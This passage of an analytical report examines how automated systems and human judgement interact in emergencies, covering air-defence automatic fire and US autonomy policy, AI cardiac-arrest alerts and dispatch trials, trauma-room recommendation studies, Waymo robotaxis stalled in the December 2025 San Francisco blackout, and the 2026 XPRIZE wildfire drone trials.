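The classifier is equally accurate in every row, so engineers can't judge from its detection and false alarm rates alone whether a crew should trust its alarms. The crew also needs to know what else is in the sky that night, which the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have struggled to find out.

### Why experience is hard to gain

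Crews see very few real attacks. The crew of the Vincennes had trained extensively, but Crowe described the engagement as one of the Navy's first experiences with Aegis in battle. Exercises can supply more attacks, but if most of the tracks in an exercise are hostile, the crew may learn to trust alarms that are much less reliable on an ordinary day.

Attackers, unlike fires, can disguise themselves. Rogers had noticed that airliners in the Gulf usually flew near the centre of their corridors, so he treated this aircraft's position as evidence that it wasn't an airliner. Crowe observed that an attacker would probably prefer to fly in a corridor if that confused the target, and could send a civilian code or none. That April, Iranian fighters threatening US ships had sent no code all day. Once an enemy learns which signs a crew treats as harmless, those signs become less reliable, so a crew's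 experience can go out of date through no fault of their own. The same can happen to a machine that has learned from past traffic.

Crews also get incomplete feedback on their decisions. They soon find out if they have shot down an airliner, but if they hold fire and the aircraft turns away, they may never learn whether its pilot intended to attack.

### For and against automatic fire

Automatic fire makes most sense when attackers arrive faster than people can assess them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones and 222 missiles against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, an average of nearly 180 a day. If 60 arrived together and an officer took a minute over each, approving fire against them all would take an hour. Some weapons arrive too fast for an officer to review even one. Crowe noted that the Silkworm, the Iranian anti-ship missile he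 feared most, would reach a ship within seconds.

The table strengthens this case, because in a mass attack most alarms are real. Mistakes may also do less harm, since firing at a decoy only wastes a missile. And the technology is familiar. ARI, a US advocacy group, notes in an April 2026 paper that Patriot, Aegis and the Phalanx gun system have for decades been able to choose and engage targets, under set conditions, without a person firing each shot.

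ARI nevertheless argues for limits. Older systems follow fixed rules that engineers can trace after an accident, whereas systems based on machine learning may fail without warning in conditions unlike their training data. An enemy can look for such failures and provoke them. Speed and lost communications make automatic fire attractive, but they also make it harder for people to notice and stop a mistake.

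Mixed airspace is a more immediate danger. The Tornado was following the published route home, which planners had drawn up without considering where the Patriot batteries were. If friendly aircraft fly through an area where batteries fire automatically, one classification error can kill their crews before anyone reacts. The danger grows if operators leave automatic fire on after an attack, when most traffic is harmless again and most alarms are false. The case for automatic fire is therefore strong for a short period in airspace that commanders have cleared, but weak for a battery waiting for a possible attack.

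ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force, with exceptions for time-critical defence. This would stop the fastest rubber-stamping, but the Patriot crew had a minute and still made the wrong choice; they needed independent information more than extra time.

### What US policy permits

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, and it doesn't require a "human in the loop", a phrase that never appears in Pentagon policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval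 from three senior officials before development and again before fielding.

Systems that protect bases or vehicles carrying personnel against "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt from that senior review if an operator supervises them and they select and engage only objects, not people. A separate exemption covers the defence of deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. Exempt systems must still pass realistic tests. They must also keep their engagements within the time and area that commanders intend, and stop or prompt the operator for input if they cannot. US policy thus already permits automatic fire in these emergencies, with a person able to intervene. Limiting targets to objects offers little protection against a mistake like the one in Kuwait, where the computer classified an aircraft carrying two people as a missile.

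On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 exemption seems to remain in force. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had warned that a rapid revision could endanger US troops and allies, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or curtailed human judgement.

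The Pentagon is preparing to use more of these weapons. In September it announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026), and in November it issued guidance to speed up the purchase of counter-drone weapons (Vincent, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, 2026).

Congress may set firmer rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate defence bill that would write the review process into law and require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The bill would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. With enough entries, the record could show how often these systems mistake friendly aircraft for threats, including cases where the crew held fire. The House version leaves more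 to the Pentagon, and the Senate rules may not survive.

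## AI advice in emergency calls and trauma rooms

When someone's heart stops, another person has to make the emergency call. The dispatcher must recognise the cardiac arrest from the caller's description, then explain how to do chest compressions until an ambulance arrives. *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on AI explanations in medicine, notes that patients are unlikely to survive after 15 minutes without compressions, and that dispatchers in Copenhagen recognised only about 75% of arrests.

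Most AI systems for medical emergencies only give advice, and a person decides whether to act on it. This avoids some of the dangers of automatic action, but the advice only helps if people use good advice and reject bad advice in the time they have.

### The Copenhagen trial

Copenhagen's emergency service tried software made by the Danish company Corti (World Economic Forum, *This AI detects cardiac arrests during emergency calls*, 2018). The software transcribed each call live and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. If the probability passed a set threshold, an alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they acted on it, they had to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately.

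*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of these alerts that ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the software flagged a call, a random number determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. The researchers later used Denmark's cardiac arrest registry to check which flagged calls were real arrests. They excluded false alarms and some other calls, such as those where somebody had already started compressions, which left 654 arrests.

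Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups. They started giving instructions for chest compressions in 65% of the arrests with an alert and 62% of those without.

Yet the software was better than the dispatchers at detecting arrests. The table covers all 169,049 calls that it analysed, including 1,110 arrests.

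| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Other calls correctly left unflagged | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 17.8% | 55.8% |

### Why a sensitive detector changed so little

Blomberg and colleagues mainly blame the way dispatchers responded to the alerts. They say they should have trained the dispatchers better, and they want the software to raise fewer false alarms. More than four in five alerts were false, so dispatchers had good reason to discount them. The software also gave no reasons for its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so dispatchers couldn't tell a well-founded alert from a poor one. Dispatchers may also have learned from the alerts and become better at recognising arrests without them, which would have hidden some of the software's benefit.

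The trial's design also left little room for improvement. It included only arrests that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of these without help. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, but the largest possible gain was 9.5. By a standard calculation, the results fit anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7, so a modest benefit remains possible.

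The software also flagged arrests only slightly earlier than dispatchers recognised them, by about 20 seconds on average.

If the software had sent an ambulance for every alert in both groups, it would have caught the 54 arrests that dispatchers missed and added 1,519 emergency ambulance trips, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra trips for each additional arrest caught. More than 80% of the alerts were false, but dispatchers had already sent the full response to nearly two-thirds of those calls, and a needless trip does little harm unless another patient is waiting. Automatic dispatch could therefore make sense in a city with ambulances to spare, although someone would still have to talk the caller through chest compressions.

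### What later trials and deployments show

A review of research published since January 2021 found only two randomised trials of AI in emergency dispatch (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*). One was the Copenhagen trial, and the other took place in two Swedish regions at times when several low-priority patients were waiting for the next ambulance (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*).

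The Swedish dispatchers selected the waiting patients on screen and pressed a button to compare them. In a random half of cases, the screen then marked the patient with the highest predicted risk. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient who later turned out to have the worst vital signs, or to be tied for the worst. Dispatchers were correct 68.3% of the time with the advice and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time. The median time between pressing the button and sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the advice and 202 seconds without it.

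The gain in accuracy only just reaches statistical significance, and the researchers say a different random seed in their method for filling in missing data could remove it. Lee and colleagues rate the trial as having a high risk of bias. Some dispatchers also seem to have repeated comparisons when they didn't get the advice, which weakens the experiment but suggests they wanted the advice.

Dispatchers chose the patient with the highest risk score 81% of the time when the screen marked that patient and 54% of the time when it didn't. The advice may have had more influence than in the Copenhagen trial because dispatchers had asked for it while choosing between a few patients. This is only a guess, because the two trials differ in many other ways.

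The Swedish dispatchers were much less successful at judging when to follow the advice. The screen also showed the model's confidence, but they followed its first choice about equally often whether confidence was high or low. That choice was correct 78.5% of the time when confidence was high and 67.4% when it was low. Spangler and colleagues estimate that always following it would have produced 72.2% correct decisions, about four percentage points more than the dispatchers achieved when free to disagree.

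Lee and colleagues also describe two follow-up studies of cardiac arrest software in routine use. In one, the software recognised 86% of arrests, in a median of 72 seconds compared with 94 for dispatchers. The other examined the software's mistakes and found that it often missed arrests when callers described the symptoms misleadingly, said the patient was breathing normally, or had trouble with the language. Some of these calls would probably mislead a dispatcher too.

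Seattle's fire department began using Corti's AI on all medical emergency calls in December 2023 without telling the public, according to *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* (Constantin, 2026). EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that the department had not addressed a 2019 memo warning of bias related to accent, disability and race, and that experts want the department to suspend the system until a public evaluation is complete. The follow-up finding on language barriers is a reason to test for the accent bias the memo warned about.

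Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of American emergency call centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications staff. Respondents wanted to begin with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

ChatCPR goes further by giving instructions for chest compressions itself. The Safar Center's *ChatCPR, A Readily Deployable AI-Enabled CPR Instructor* reports that it met every criterion in simulated emergencies and outperformed dispatchers in every comparison based on anonymized real calls. Neither test shows whether a frightened caller would follow its instructions in a live emergency. But there is clear room for improvement, since dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial gave CPR instructions in fewer than two-thirds of cardiac arrests.

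### Information or a recommendation in the trauma room

Doctors treating a badly injured child may have minutes to decide whether the child needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested AI support for these two decisions with 35 clinicians from six American health systems. Most were surgeons or emergency physicians, and many were still in training.

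Each clinician worked through 12 cases based on real patients, which the researchers chose because at least one of the two decisions was borderline. A recorded voice took about 90 seconds to describe the injury, vital signs and examination. A clock counted down, and the clinician had to finish within 30 seconds of the recording's end.

The clinicians had no AI support in three cases. In three others, as the recording played, a display collected the findings and highlighted anything abnormal. In the remaining six, the same display also showed a risk estimate and a recommendation for each treatment once the recording ended. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its errors. They gave each clinician 12 recommendations, three of them deliberately wrong, and warned that the system could make mistakes but did not say how often.

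Without support, clinicians made the correct decision a little more than half the time. Their odds of doing so were 1.8 times as high when a display gave them both information and recommendations. A display with information alone brought a smaller gain that could have been due to chance. The direct comparison between the two displays was also inconclusive, so the study doesn't establish that adding recommendations is better than showing information alone. Neither display slowed the clinicians down.

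Many recommendations came too late to affect clinicians' decisions. In about half of the decisions, clinicians gave their first answer before hearing the examination findings. In a third of the decisions where the AI made a recommendation, clinicians had moved on to the next case before it appeared.

| | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 203 | 71 |
| Clinician's final answer correct | 132 (65%) | 36 (51%) |
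| Clinician's final answer wrong | 69 (34%) | 34 (48%) |
| No answer in time | 2 | 1 |

The researchers gave wrong recommendations only on borderline decisions, which clinicians found harder anyway, so the difference between the columns isn't a clean measure of the harm from bad advice. The changes of mind are more revealing. Clinicians switched to a wrong answer only twice after a wrong recommendation appeared. After correct recommendations, they switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 15 times and kept a wrong answer 51 times. Deciding first protected them from bad advice but also kept them from using good advice. Of the 12 decisions where a wrong recommendation appeared before the clinician had answered, six ended in the wrong answer.

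Some of the overall improvement can't have come from the recommendations. The two displays were identical until the recording ended, yet final answers given before then were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 55% in the cases with information alone. Clinicians who corrected a wrong answer after the recording would explain part of this gap, because their earlier wrong answers aren't counted in these figures, and chance may explain the rest.

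Mastrianni and colleagues describe a timing dilemma. Early advice can still shape a decision, but it relies on fewer facts. Later advice is likely to be more accurate but less useful. They suggest that AI could instead help doctors decide whether to wait. For example, it could estimate how likely a brain scan is to change the recommendation, how long the scan will take and how the patient may deteriorate in the meantime.

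Eighteen clinicians said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them. Some feared legal trouble if they overrode the system and turned out to be wrong, and a surgical resident thought junior doctors might be afraid to contradict it. A hospital that punishes doctors for disagreeing with the software gives it much of the authority to decide, even though the doctors remain fully responsible.

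### When trusted medics disagree

Two physicians independently reviewed the records to determine which patients had needed blood, and the researchers scored the answers against those judgments. They excluded four cases on which the physicians disagreed, although medics in the field have to make a decision in such cases too.

In the Moment, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, focuses mainly on battlefield triage, where medics must decide whom to treat first and may disagree because they have different priorities. One medic might favour the worst injured and another those most likely to survive. The programme aims to measure how trusted medics differ in their priorities, build algorithms that reproduce a chosen medic's priorities, and test whether people are then more willing to delegate decisions to the algorithms.

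*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* supports the idea that people will delegate more readily to an AI system that reflects their priorities. That is useful for adoption, but it doesn't show that using such a system helps more patients survive. Somebody also has to choose whose priorities the system will follow, and should do so before an emergency, when there is time to debate the choice.

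AI also agrees with experts most easily where agreement matters least, in cases where the experts agree with each other. In one study that Lee and colleagues review, GPT-4o Mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model, agreed with paramedics about which ambulance request should come first 76.5% of the time, and 93.8% of the time when the paramedics were unanimous. A high average score could therefore hide poor performance on the disputed cases that In the Moment is about.

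### What ambulance crews say

Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians for *From 911 to Hospital*. Nineteen described how information gets worse as it passes from caller to dispatcher to crew. One had arrived at calls for abdominal pain and found patients in full cardiac arrest. An AI system that relied on the dispatcher's notes would start with the same mistakes.

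Nine of the 25 clinicians said that people under stress fall back on their training rather than rise to the occasion. They also described tunnel vision, in which concentrating on the most urgent treatment makes them miss other things. Hou and colleagues compare this reliance on training to how Klein's fire commanders recognised familiar situations. The comparison only partly fits, because one clinician said that going by instinct leads to mistakes and that crews follow protocol instead. Twelve had only basic certification and averaged less than two and a half years of experience, so they may not have seen enough emergencies to rely on recognition.

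The researchers asked the clinicians to imagine a perfectly accurate AI. The clinicians suggested using it to record what they did and when, track the steps in a protocol, calculate doses and check a drug before they gave it. Some also wanted help with diagnosis. The clinicians rarely suggested using AI when arriving at the scene or first meeting the patient.

They were warier of current AI. Nineteen worried about errors and 15 about disruption to their work. Eleven feared losing professional control, including a paramedic who said that crews would become "just bodies that move other bodies around". Another pointed out that if the AI chose the wrong protocol, the clinician would still be liable.

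Hou and colleagues recommend that in the most serious cases, such as cardiac arrest, AI should silently collect data and never show a prompt that a clinician has to evaluate. But they also want alerts for things a crew may have overlooked, and tunnel vision is probably worst in those same cases. Both recommendations can be followed if the alerts are simple enough. A crew can act at once on a spoken reminder that the next dose is due, but it has to evaluate a suggested diagnosis.

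### The decision to shock

Crews already leave some actions to machines. For example, an automatic CPR device can keep up chest compressions while they move the patient. An automated external defibrillator, found in many public buildings, also automates a medical judgement. A bystander sticks two pads to the patient's chest, and the device analyses the heart's electrical rhythm to determine whether a shock could help. If so, fully automatic models warn everyone to stand clear, then deliver the shock. Semi-automatic models wait for the rescuer to press a button, but won't deliver a shock if they find no suitable rhythm. Defibrillators implanted in patients at high risk shock the heart without anyone's approval.

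This decision is much easier to automate than triage because the electrical signal is a highly valid cue, and engineers can test a device on large collections of recordings that specialists have already classified. The review *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* lists six studies of AI for use during resuscitation, including work on classifying heart rhythms and predicting whether a shock will succeed.

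Bystanders also attach a defibrillator only to someone who has collapsed, which makes its shocks more likely to be correct. In the Copenhagen trial, about one in five cardiac arrest patients had a rhythm that a shock could treat. A defibrillator that recognised 90% of these rhythms and wrongly shocked 5% of the other patients would be close to the minimum performance that the American Heart Association has recommended since the 1990s. Among 100 cardiac arrest patients, it would give 18 correct shocks and 4 wrong ones, so about 82% of its shocks would be correct. The Copenhagen software recognised a similar share of cardiac arrests, but only 18% of its alerts were correct because fewer than one call in a hundred was about a cardiac arrest.

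A needless shock interrupts chest compressions but does little other harm to a patient whose heart has stopped, while waiting for a doctor to read the rhythm could be fatal. The rescuer using a semi-automatic defibrillator therefore relies on its diagnosis. Before pressing the button, the rescuer makes sure that nobody is touching the patient, which the device can't detect.

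## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

A rescuer who presses the button on a defibrillator is standing beside it, but when a Waymo driverless taxi needs a person's agreement, it sends a question to a remote assistant. The assistant may be in Arizona, Michigan or the Philippines, and also answers questions from the rest of the fleet. This works as long as few cars need an answer at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused hundreds of cars to raise the same question within a few hours.

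### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

The outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to the utility PG&E (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). PG&E attributed the outage to a fire at one of its substations. Nearly a third of the city lost power, and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo (2026) later gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. At first, the company says, they had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests for remote help rose far above normal, responses slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned the company's chief executive and asked him or her to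 take the cars off the road immediately, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, at least 63 cases according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026). Waymo points out that some of the 1,593 stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion.

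In January, a Waymo representative spoke of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The city's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes three that affected the fire department. A Waymo car was blocking traffic when the first firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 p.m., and they had to move it to make way for other crews. A disabled car stopped an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked the way to a fire in Chinatown, and a dispatcher who called Waymo's hotline for first responders was still on hold about ten minutes later.

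Dispatchers made 31 calls to that hotline, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. It concedes its records can't fully separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout, and believes busy staff left many incidents unreported. Waymo, for example, knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city documented at least four.

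The two accounts also differ on when the trouble began. The car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before the surge that Waymo describes, so slow answers from remote staff may not explain every case.

### A question the car could often answer

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then goes in turn. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Before crossing, the software sometimes requests a "confirmation check", in which a remote assistant verifies that it is safe and appropriate to proceed. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service.

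Waymo describes remote assistance as advice that the car can use or reject. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), the company says that the car's software resolves the vast majority of its requests for help before an assistant answers. But Waymo's filing to the CPUC says that cars unsure about a dark intersection wait for the answer. In those cases, the car needs a person's approval to move, so the assistance is more than advice.

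In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith questions whether a car that simply pauses in a lane of traffic, which a human driver would not do, is as autonomous as Waymo says. Engineers class Waymo's cars as "level 4", meaning that they need no human to take over and can bring themselves to a safe stop. Smith writes that a car that pauses in traffic arguably belongs at level 3.

A check that takes a few seconds causes so little delay that it is worth having even if it prevents very few mistakes. When it takes several minutes and an ambulance is behind the car, waiting may do far more harm than the check prevents. The blackout made the wait longer, so a precaution that made sense on Friday was hazardous by Saturday evening.

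### How the backlog grows

Suppose remote staff can clear 40 requests a minute and 60 arrive each minute, so the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait 200 ÷ 40 = 5 minutes for an answer. After half an hour, 600 are waiting, and the newest will wait 15 minutes.

The backlog also outlasts the surge. If arrivals then fall to 30 a minute, the queue shrinks by only 10 a minute and takes staff an hour to clear. This may partly explain why reports of stuck cars in San Francisco were most frequent between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Cars returning to their depots also had to cross dark intersections.

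These rates are invented because the real ones are not public. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

The example is also simpler than a real street. A waiting car may send no further requests, which limits the queue, but it can trap other cars behind it. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so staff may have needed to release particular cars first. A first-come, first-served queue won't do that, and it gives a car in front of an ambulance no priority over one on an empty side street. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Waymo has since told the city that it is creating a kind of triage.

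Outside engineers disagreed about how far the queue was to blame. Several suspected at first that the blackout had cut mobile phone service, leaving cars unable to reach anyone. Waymo partly supported this at the time, telling reporters that the outage's "impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025, *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*). In its January filing, Waymo attributed the delays to the number of requests and didn't mention connectivity. Philip Koopman, a driverless car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

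Waymo called the combination of circumstances a "novel challenge", but Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, had said just after the blackout that California loses power all the time. The hotline, at least, had already failed during another emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response and the mayor had to text the company.

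### When every car has the same doubt

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reported about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The company plans its staffing from past requests by city and time of day, and from expected trips and mileage.

This method is reasonable if the cars need help independently. Suppose that 800 cars each need help once every 40 minutes on average, for unrelated reasons such as a badly parked van or a confusing set of cones. Together they would send about 20 requests a minute. The number would vary by chance, but it would exceed 40 in only about one minute a month. A team that can clear 40 a minute seems to have plenty of spare capacity.

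Now suppose that the power goes out and each car needs help every 13 minutes. That is only three times as often, and it wouldn't look alarming in any single car. But all 800 cars need more help at the same time, so one car's busy minutes are no longer offset by another's quiet ones. Together they send about 60 requests a minute until the power returns or the cars leave the road.

Fleet growth makes this problem worse. When requests are independent, random swings become smaller relative to the total as a fleet grows, so a company needs fewer assistants per car. Better software also reduces the number of requests. Waymo expects requests per mile to keep falling and says its staffing will change accordingly. Both trends make it sensible to have fewer assistants per car on an ordinary day, but that leaves fewer to help when one event affects the whole fleet.

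A good safety record is little help in predicting this. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. That figure measures how well individual cars avoid crashes, mostly with the traffic lights working, so it could remain just as good while several hundred cars stood still.

### One answer for a whole district

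Waymo made two main changes. An internal alert now warns staff of a sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights, so they can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out and send that information to the cars. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that Waymo's Chinmay Jain told city supervisors in March 2026 that cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dead traffic lights.

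The company has replaced hundreds of small approvals with one decision about the whole area. This is a much better use of a person's time when most of the questions have the same answer.

Letting the cars act alone removes a check when the streets are most chaotic. Police officers directed traffic by hand at some intersections during the blackout, and a car following the four-way-stop rule there would be wrong to do so. If a region's outage mark is mistaken or outdated, it could also mislead every car in the area at once. That danger is realistic, since PG&E's estimates of when power would return proved too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco's report on the March hearing. Cummings would rather keep people available, and in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* she calls for federal rules that guarantee backup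 remote operations in a catastrophic failure.

How much the change reduces safety depends on how accurate the check was. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan wrongly answered "No", which led the car to drive past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and one case doesn't show how often assistants are wrong.

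Waymo's 7,000 crossings are weaker evidence for removing the check than they seem, because the figure doesn't separate crossings that an assistant confirmed from those the car made alone. The change is still probably right for an ordinary dark intersection, where the car already has a rule to follow and a long wait is clearly harmful. The change would be much riskier if it also stopped cars from requesting help when they detect an officer in the road.

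Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes another approach in its letter to Markey. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, adds staff or makes fewer robotaxis available. This approach keeps the human check, but Zoox has to act early because cars already in traffic take time to clear.

### What regulators required

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses the vehicles, adopted new rules in April 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. When local officials declare an emergency zone, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The rules also set standards for remote staff, require companies to report immobilised vehicles, and let the DMV limit a company's fleet size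 when public safety requires it. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

Some of this was already planned before the blackout. An analysis by the California Legislature traces the 30-second limit to a law passed in 2024. That law also requires the person answering to know the situation of all the company's cars on the road.

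These rules directly address the dispatcher's wait on hold. They do less about the queue of requests from stalled cars, because the 30-second limit covers only calls from first responders. A company with a large backlog may also struggle to clear a zone in two minutes if its cars are waiting for permission to move.

San Francisco asked the CPUC to go further and work with the DMV to make companies write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, consult local agencies about them and test them in joint exercises. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a ruling proposed in September, instead deals with permits, exemptions, airports and vehicles built without driver controls. A month earlier, the commission had approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

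A bill from the California lawmaker Dave Cortese would require one remote worker for every three vehicles (Awesome Capital, 2026). At that ratio, a fleet of 3,000 cars would need 1,000 people, about 14 times as many as Waymo had on duty in February. Most would have little to do on a normal day. Marking a region is a far cheaper way to deal with a blackout, but spare staff could also help in an emergency nobody had planned for.

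### Fireworks and floods

Waymo cars got in the way during later emergencies in 2026 too. During a shooting in Austin, one obstructed an ambulance, and a police officer moved it by hand, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Waymo says this took under three minutes in all, and the ambulance found another route. San Francisco's fire chief told federal officials that the cars' "default is to freeze" and that they were frequently blocking fire stations, according to remarks reproduced in askhoma's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*.

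Three days after California's emergency rules took effect, crowds leaving the Fourth of July fireworks filled the roads of San Francisco's Presidio. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the traffic, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

Waymo acted earlier than it had in the blackout when a storm flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November 2026. It had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars still caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets. A region mark that sets how cars treat dark traffic lights doesn't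 help at a flooded intersection. Having fewer cars on the road helps in both cases, but Waymo can only reduce its fleet beforehand if there is some warning, as with a storm but not an earthquake.

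## Autonomous drones against small wildfires: the 2026 Alaska trials

In June 2026, the finalists in the XPRIZE Wildfire competition sent autonomous drones to find a small fire in nearly empty Alaskan country and put it out before it grew. This is a much narrower job than a robotaxi's, which has to cope with whatever happens on a city street. XPRIZE, a non-profit that offers large cash prizes for solving neglected problems, launched the $11 million competition in 2023 with two tracks, one for detecting fires from space and one for fighting them with autonomous machines.

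In the second track, a team had ten minutes to detect and suppress a high-risk fire in an area of 1,000 square kilometres, the equivalent of a square about 32 km on each side, without touching any decoys, according to XPRIZE's *Finalist Teams Book* (2026). Each system also had to watch the area for eight hours and deal with up to three fires without human intervention, according to XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026), a log of the trials near the town of Nenana.

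The trials used real fires. Mouallem, in *How to win an XPRIZE*, describes controlled burns, with University of Alaska volunteers standing by to put out any that the machines missed. The volunteers also lit barbecues and campfires as decoys. A caption in the XPRIZE log calls the test fire "simulated", presumably because people built and lit it to stand in for a wildfire.

In January, XPRIZE named five finalists, who shared $750,000, according to XPRIZE's *Meet the Future of Autonomous Wildfire Response* (2026). Three of them withdrew before being tested. FireSwarm left to concentrate on selling its product, and Data Blanket also dropped out. Wildfire Quest, a partnership between Californian high school students and professional drone companies, had failed to get FAA approval for its suppressant capsule and had improvised with vacuum-sealed bags of water. It withdrew hours before its test,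 and XPRIZE wouldn't tell Mouallem why. AURA Foresight, which combined British and Australian semifinalists, took an open place only weeks before the tests. That left AURA, the American defence company Anduril and the German company Dryad Networks.

### How the three systems worked

All three systems first detect a possible fire, then verify it, then send a drone to suppress it.

| | Anduril | AURA Foresight | Dryad |
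|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Infrared sensors on a ground tower, and more sensors on aircraft | Cameras on boom lifts that look for smoke | Ground sensors that detect gases from smouldering |
| Verification | Software combines the readings, and the suppression drone checks the spot with its own infrared sensor | A small drone with thermal cameras and a laser rangefinder | A drone with infrared and ordinary cameras |
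| Suppression | Balls of fire retardant | Balloons, from a coordinated fleet of drones | Up to 100 litres of suppressant |

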